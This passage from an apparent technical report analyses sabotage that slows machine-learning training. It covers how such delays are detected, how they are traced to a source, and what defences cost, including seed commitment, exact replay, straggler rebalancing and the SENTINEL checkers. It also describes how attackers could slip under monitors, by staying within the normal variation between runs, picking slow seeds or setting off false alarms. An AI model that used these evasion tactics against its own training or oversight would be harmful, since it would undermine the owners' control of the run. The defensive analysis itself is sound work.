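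These checks are reasonable, but an attacker who knew about them might stay within their limits. Rahaman and colleagues note that sabotage that stalls learning can stay within the natural variation between runs. The tests of pilot curves, loss forecasts and failure monitors described here did not involve an attacker. ByteDance's experiments were closer to an attack. Lin and colleagues added load to a GPU, and Deng and colleagues injected seven kinds of fault, including extra computation and network traffic, but nobody in either experiment was trying to avoid detection.

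*An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training* (2023), which describes an attack on accuracy, treats any noticeable increase in training time as a sign that could expose the attack. An attacker who wants to delay training can't avoid that increase, and can only keep it small or make it look ordinary.

### How many runs it takes

A small slow-down can be hard to tell from normal variation between runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of steps needed to reach a target varies between clean runs with a standard deviation of 2%, and that an attack adds 3%. Even if the owner knows the clean average exactly, attacked runs would average only 1.5 standard deviations above it. About one clean run in 15 would be at least that slow by chance.

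An owner willing to accept a 5% rate of false alarms would set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.3% above the average. A single attacked run would cross it only 44% of the time. Averaging over n attacked runs divides the standard deviation by √n, and for an 80% chance of detection the owner needs

n ≥ [(1.645 + 0.842) × 2 / 3]² ≈ 2.7

or three runs.

| Attacked runs | Chance of detecting a 3% attack | Chance of detecting a 5% attack |
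|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 80% |
| 2 | 68% | 97% |
| 3 | 83% | more than 99% |

A company that retrains a small model every night could complete three runs by the end of the week. Developers usually train the largest models only once. In the earlier example of a 90-day run that cost $216 million, a 3% attack would waste about $6.5 million, and confirming it with two more runs would cost $432 million.

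Detection is harder in practice because the owner has to estimate what is normal. If both the average and the spread have to come from the same experiment, the owner needs about seven clean runs and seven attacked ones for the same 80% chance of detection. A forecast can replace the clean runs, but it has its own error. If a forecast of K has a standard deviation of 10%, the chance of detecting a 3% attack in one run falls to about 9%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. Checking the loss at many points in the same run doesn't solve this, since a run that is slow by chance at one point is likely to be slow at the next.

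Time per step is much easier to test because one run provides thousands of measurements. If each step's time varied independently by 2%, the average of 100 steps would vary by only 0.2%. At three seconds a step, a sudden 3% rise would be obvious within five minutes. Real step times are not fully independent, so detection might take longer, but the owner would not have to repeat the run. The owner would still need an outside reference to detect a slow-down that was present from the first step.

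### From a delay to a culprit

An owner who detects a delay can look for its source by restarting from the same checkpoint with one thing changed at a time, such as the machines, the software or the data. If the delay disappears with a different machine, the original machine was probably involved. This test is practical for t, but for K, random variation can hide the effect, so Rahaman and colleagues say attribution is difficult without a controlled comparison run.

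Finding the source of a slowdown does not establish intent. In one of Devraj and colleagues' tests, a GPU came last in 98% of steps and was again the slowest when they repeated the job, though nobody had sabotaged it. Persistent slowness is therefore consistent with a faulty or badly placed machine as well as a patient attacker.

Tampering with randomness can be hard to tell from chance. Yuan and colleagues point out that an owner would struggle to prove the dropout attack they describe to an outside auditor, because ordinary dropout might have switched off the same neurons. This argument gets weaker as the pattern gets less likely. The arrangement of starting weights that Grosse and colleagues describe is too unlikely to reasonably blame on chance. A programming error could still have sorted the weights, though, and the weights alone don't identify who wrote the code.

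Ordinary fault monitoring is mostly enough for sudden, severe delays. Mycroft, for example, can lead engineers to a stalled GPU in under two minutes. Monitoring is less adequate for a steady 10% slow-down, which is common and falls below Mycroft's threshold, and it fails when the model learns slowly. K. Grosse and colleagues' survey of troubleshooting advice suggests that the owner of such a model would probably look for a bug or change the design.

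Even excellent fault monitoring would not have settled the two court cases in China, because a graph of GPU speed cannot show why the ByteDance intern did what he did or whether the Beijing engineer deleted the files by mistake. Login records and the code's change history could help establish what the intern did and for how long.

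## Which defences work, and what they cost

An owner who can't reliably detect a slow-down attack can still make one harder to carry out, or limit the delay it causes. Few of the available tools have been tested against an attacker who wanted to cause delay.

| Defence | What it protects | What researchers tested it against |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable data order and starting weights | Number of steps (K) | Forged training records |
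| Exact replay of training steps | K | No attacker |
| Limit on model growth | Time per step (t) | Poisoned photographs |
| Moving work away from slow machines | t | Artificially slowed machines |
| Faster recovery from stops | Lost time (D) | Faults |
| Checking values from strangers' machines | K and model quality | Simulated hostile workers |

### Committing to a random order

Shumailov and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent, like cryptography, depends on randomness, and that a tampered random number generator can undermine either. They want developers to be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe a way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They designed the procedure so that regulators could check which data a developer had used, but an owner could also apply it to its own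 systems.

The procedure uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one bit of the file.

1. The owner hashes every training example.
2. The owner joins these hashes to a random number r and hashes the result, which gives a seed: s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r).
3. Before training starts, the owner stores s where nobody involved in the run can change it.
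4. Publicly known programs turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples.
5. The training program saves a checkpoint at least twice per epoch.
6. Afterwards, a checker recalculates s from the data, regenerates the weights and the order, and compares them with the saved run.

Regenerated starting weights should exactly match those used in training, so comparing the two rules out the rearranged weights that Grosse and colleagues used. Choi and colleagues consider statistical tests of starting weights too loose to stop an attacker.

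The order of the data is harder to check because a checkpoint contains no list of examples. The checker relies on the fact that a model fits examples it has just seen slightly better than similar ones it hasn't. If the examples assigned to one stretch of training show no such improvement at the next checkpoint, the model probably trained on something else. With a 1% sample of the examples, these tests add 1.3% to the computation, assuming that running a model takes a third as much computation as training it.

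The tests show which stretch an example belonged to but not its position within the stretch, so an attacker who sorted the examples within a stretch could pass them. In the main experiment, on a language model with 124 million weights, each stretch lasted 1,000 steps. Retraining a stretch from its first checkpoint could expose the attack, but the run had 18 stretches, so each one retrained would add 5.6% to the computation.

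Choi and colleagues tested their methods against forged records, such as two runs spliced together, but not against slow-down attacks. They acknowledge that an undeclared cut in the learning rate might hide tampering, and such a cut could itself slow training. The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the owner would have to commit to the data before they exist.

### When the checker is compromised

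Logging the examples in each batch and comparing the log with the committed order would be simpler, but it could miss tampering. Tampered storage software could give the training program sorted examples and write the committed order in the log, and a checker that used the same software would find nothing wrong. Most of the places where Shumailov and colleagues expect tampering, including the disk and the operating system, lie beneath the training program and could affect the log too.

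The checker needs its own machine, with its own copies of the data and software, because an attacker who controlled the machine it ran on could make it report a match regardless of what had happened. It should examine checkpoints as well as logs.

The random seed r is another weak point. Choi and colleagues let the trainer choose it from about 4.3 billion values, so that one dataset can be used for several experiments. Even trying every seed would not produce a fully sorted order, but an insider could run 100 small pilots with different seeds and choose the slowest. If K varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2%, the slowest of 100 would need about 5% more steps than average. The full run would be slowed this much only if the same seed was also slow there, which is doubtful.

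*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes its seed from the latest block of a blockchain, which nobody can predict. This is meant to stop people from claiming a reward for training they did earlier, but an unpredictable public seed would also stop an insider from choosing the seed.

No choice of seed protects against poisoned examples that a supplier delivers before the owner hashes the data, because the owner would commit to them along with the rest of the data.

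### Reproducing the software's work

Retraining part of a run rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and different machines add them in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model trained with software that fixes the order of every operation, so anyone can replay a training step on a single ordinary computer and get the same result to the last bit.

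This precision makes training much slower. On 48 GPUs, ordinary software processed 1.136 million tokens a second, while the reproducible version processed 217,500. Hashing the model's state at every step, as the team did in the real run, lowered that to 169,400. The run took 27.8 days, but ordinary software could have processed the same text in about four. That is a slow-down factor of 6.7, more than most of the attacks described earlier achieved. The model's loss was also about 0.2 higher than an ordinary version's, because the team used less precise numbers to recover some of the speed.

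The checkable data order does not cause the slowdown. Donaghy and colleagues fed the same data in the same order to the ordinary software, so an owner could adopt the data order alone. Exact replay would reveal a library that secretly altered updates, but not a slow machine, because a delayed step produces the same bits as one that finishes on time.

Meta uses a more limited check to find servers that make arithmetic errors. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers run the same short training job on many servers and look for results that differ from the rest. In one run on about 32,000 GPUs, arithmetic errors on seven servers caused 37 interruptions, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days.

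Controlling which software enters the cluster is necessary but not enough. A signature can show that a package is the one its publisher released but, as Rahaman and colleagues point out, not what the package does to gradients and weights once it runs. Five malware scanners failed to flag their attack program. A short test run on a trusted installation might expose such a program, unless it stayed inactive during tests.

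Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's recovery system can also return to an earlier version of the training code. They designed this to recover from human error, but it could undo an insider's latest change too.

### Filtering data and limiting growth

An owner could try to filter out poisoned examples by scoring all the data with an existing model and discarding whatever looks unusually hard to learn. If scoring an example takes a third as much compute as training on it, one pass adds about 0.3% to the compute for a 100-epoch image run. For Reflection AI's Beam, which read its data only 1.73 times on average, a scoring model of the same size would have added about 19%, and one a tenth the size about 2%.

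If poisoned images slow training only because the model learns nothing from them, as Chen and Li's results suggest, filtering them out would shorten each epoch and restore the normal speed. But the filter could also discard hard examples that are rare and useful, which could make the model worse.

Limiting growth also lowers the model's quality, as Lu and colleagues' cap on the number of blobs did. A cap suits an owner who cares more about finishing on time than about the quality of the model.

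### Moving work away from slow machines

The simplest response to a slow machine is to remove it. Lablup's operators repeatedly excluded the same few servers for slowness, but they had no speed measurements for individual steps and could identify these servers only by comparing training sessions.

Removal also discards the work a slow machine could still do. Malleus, the system built by Li and colleagues, measures how slow each GPU is and then divides the work unevenly. A slow GPU gets fewer layers of the model or less data, and Malleus excludes it only if it would hold up the others too much. In theory, if n of N GPUs are slow and the i-th takes xᵢ times as long as normal, the best possible slow-down factor is

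N / (N − n + Σᵢ 1/xᵢ)

With 64 GPUs, one of which takes 2.6 times as long as normal, this gives 64/63.4, or about 1.01. The team tested Malleus on 64 GPUs by running extra programs on some of them. The table gives seconds per step for a model with 110 billion weights.

| Slow GPUs | Ordinary software | After removing affected servers | Malleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| One, mildly slow | 41.4 | 22.3 | 20.1 |
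| Three, on different servers | 86.1 | 30.3 | 21.8 |
| Eight on one server, one on another | 106.1 | 26.1 | 22.3 |

With one mildly slow GPU, Malleus reduced the slow-down factor from 2.16 to 1.05. It moved the work in about five seconds, while restarting the ordinary software without the affected servers took 199 to 442 seconds. The test did not include an attacker trying to evade Malleus.

Later results are less impressive. *ElasWave* (2025) describes a test in which one artificially slowed worker reduced training speed to 93.1%, 86.5% or 80.9% of normal. Rebalancing raised these figures to 95.1%, 93.7% and 90.5%, recovering about half the lost speed in the two more severe cases but only 29% in the mildest, which a careful attacker would choose.

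In *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs*, Zhang and Shen (2025) directly measured how long training took to reach a target accuracy. Their system, STAR, predicts which workers will be slow and chooses how many updates to combine at once. Training with STAR reached the target accuracy in 48–84% less time than with earlier systems when central servers collected the updates, and in 51–70% less when the workers exchanged them directly. The models were small, and the delays came from competition for processors and network capacity.

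### Recovering from stops

On a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to ten minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training.

One defence divides the GPUs into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a machine fails, only its group stops. The returning group copies the current state from the others and sends a gradient of zero until it has caught up. This reduces the delay from ten minutes to three and raises productive time to 80%. Tests on 256 GPUs showed no significant loss of quality.

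The shorter restart delay would matter even more under attack. If a saboteur doubled the failure rate to one every nine minutes, a ten-minute restart would usually not finish before the next failure. With a three-minute restart, about two thirds of the time would still be productive. This assumes that engineers can find the saboteur's target as easily as an ordinary fault. Meta's diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 test failures, but nobody had tried to disguise those failures.

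Redundancy can avoid most of these pauses. *SPARe* proposes giving several groups the same share of the data, so that training still covers that share if one group fails. Each step then takes two to three times the normal computation, which is worthwhile only if pauses would otherwise waste even more.

### Checking strangers' work

Some projects train a model on strangers' machines, each running a few layers in a pipeline. Robust aggregation can't check what the machines pass to each other, because the next stage needs each individual output rather than a combination of them.

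Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted checkers between the stages. In the forward direction, a checker receives activations, the outputs of the layers before it. In the backward direction, it receives the gradients that the earlier layers need for their updates. For each stage, it keeps a running average of normal values:

mₜ = 0.9mₜ₋₁ + 0.1h̄ₜ

Here h̄ₜ is the average activation from that stage's workers at step t. For gradients, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The checker measures how far each worker's values are from the running average in four ways, including the average difference and the share of values with the wrong sign. It flags a worker if any of the four is far outside its usual range.

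A flagged worker's values no longer affect the running average, and the checker sends stored averages in place of the affected gradients. It also warns later checkers, so that they don't flag honest workers for errors those workers received. Five violations lead to a ban, though 100 clean steps cancel one. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban.

In the hardest main test, three of the eight workers (37.5%) in each attacked stage were hostile. The test used a language model with 600 million weights, spread across 128 workers, and the hostile workers used a random mixture of attacks. The published percentages are consistent with the following counts.

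| Training text | Hostile workers banned | Honest workers banned | Average steps to a ban | Final loss | Final loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 36 of 39 | 7 | 78 | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| FineWeb | 36 of 39 | 8 | 66 | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| OpenWebText | 34 of 39 | 3 | 53 | 3.784 | 3.778 |

SENTINEL kept the loss close to normal, but it is weakest against the mild attacks that could cause delay. In a test with 25% hostile workers, it caught none of those that reversed their gradients, and the loss after 5,000 steps was 3.893, compared with 3.819 without an attack. It also missed an attack that flipped the sign of 1% of the gradient values, which raised the loss to 3.990. Dolatabadi and colleagues regard the harm from undetected attacks as limited, but under the earlier loss formula, with a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.15, these losses would correspond to slow-down factors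 of about 1.26 and 1.68.

SENTINEL doesn't catch participants who are merely slow. All four of its measurements concern the values themselves, so it doesn't flag correct values that arrive late. In its "delay attack", participants send values from 100 steps earlier, and the checkers detect that these values are wrong.

Other parts of a shared system have to handle lateness. In SWARM, the framework the team adapted SENTINEL for, coordinators send each piece of work to an available machine, so a slow machine should receive less work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that where many workers do the same job, the system can also continue once, say, 90% have reported, and add late updates to the next batch.

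At the prices Dolatabadi and colleagues quote, 32 checkers would add about 3% to the bill for 128 workers, and SWARM needs similar coordinators anyway. The larger requirement is an initial period with only honest workers, which lasted for 1,000 of the 5,000 steps. Having a second worker repeat every calculation would catch all the attacks but halve the training speed.

### Defences that cause delay

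Responding to an alarm takes time, and some alarms are false. Zhang and Shen found that classifying workers as slow after a fixed period, such as five seconds, gave false positive rates of 10–23% and false negative rates of 4–25%. Waiting longer before raising an alarm should reduce false positives, but it also delays the run further when a machine has failed. *FFTrainer* (2025) describes the same problem in detecting workers that have stopped, since honest workers can get out of sync.

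Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance isolates suspect machines without waiting for an exact diagnosis, because a delay could leave thousands of GPUs idle. This makes sense for ordinary faults, but an attacker who could make healthy machines look suspicious might get them removed.

SENTINEL is vulnerable to the same tactic. When more than 60% of the hostile workers coordinated their attacks, it flagged many more honest workers. In one test on a larger model, it banned five honest workers for every three hostile ones.

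Responding to a slowdown can also slow other jobs. Zhang and Shen switched one job to asynchronous updates, a common remedy for stragglers. The switch increased that job's processor and network use, and a neighbouring job's step times rose from 600–1,200 milliseconds to 800–1,600.

An attacker might therefore do more damage by triggering a defence than by slowing a machine. If someone briefly slows a GPU once an hour, and the owner restarts the run without that GPU each time, the run loses 12% of its time at 442 seconds per restart. With Malleus, the run would lose about 0.1%, because moving the work takes only five seconds.

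### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check adds 2% to the length of every run. If d is the average delay without the check and d′ the average delay with it, both as shares of a clean run, the check saves time only if

d − d′ > 0.02

If one run in 20 is attacked and each attack adds 10% to the training time, the average delay is 0.5%. A check that adds 2% to every run would then take more time than it saved, even if it stopped every attack. If each attack doubles the training time, the average delay is 5%, and the check has to prevent 40% of that delay to break even.

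A check can be worth running because it also catches ordinary faults, even if attacks alone would not justify it. The table uses two straggler studies, one by Lin and colleagues and one cited by Lablup. In the second, 59% of large jobs had slow machines, and the average delay was about 35%. For the table, that average is assumed to cover only the affected jobs.

| Source of delay | Average delay | Share the check must prevent |
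|---|---|---|
| One run in 20 attacked, 10% longer | 0.5% | Cannot pay |
| One run in 20 attacked, twice as long | 5% | 40% |
| All stragglers at ByteDance | 11.6% | 17% |
| Mainly faulty machines at ByteDance | 1.5% | Cannot pay |
| Slow machines in the study Lablup cites | 20% | 10% |

At ByteDance, most stragglers came from unevenly divided work, so a check that only found bad machines would have prevented little of the delay.

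If a check adds 2% to training time, one false alarm a day that causes a ten-minute restart adds another 0.7%, so the check would have to save 2.7% to break even. An attacker who could trigger ten such restarts a day would add about 7%.

On the 90-day run that costs $216 million, the 2% check takes 1.8 days and costs $4.3 million. Putting a higher price on each day of delay helps to justify checks that run on separate machines, which cost money without holding up the run, but not the 2% check, which delays the run itself. Choi and colleagues' tests, at 1.3% of the computation, would cost about $2.8 million.

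A check that runs only once can be worthwhile even if attacks are very rare. If regenerating and comparing the starting weights took ten minutes, it would add less than 0.01% to the 90-day run. The check would save time on average if tampered weights doubled the length of more than one run in 13,000.
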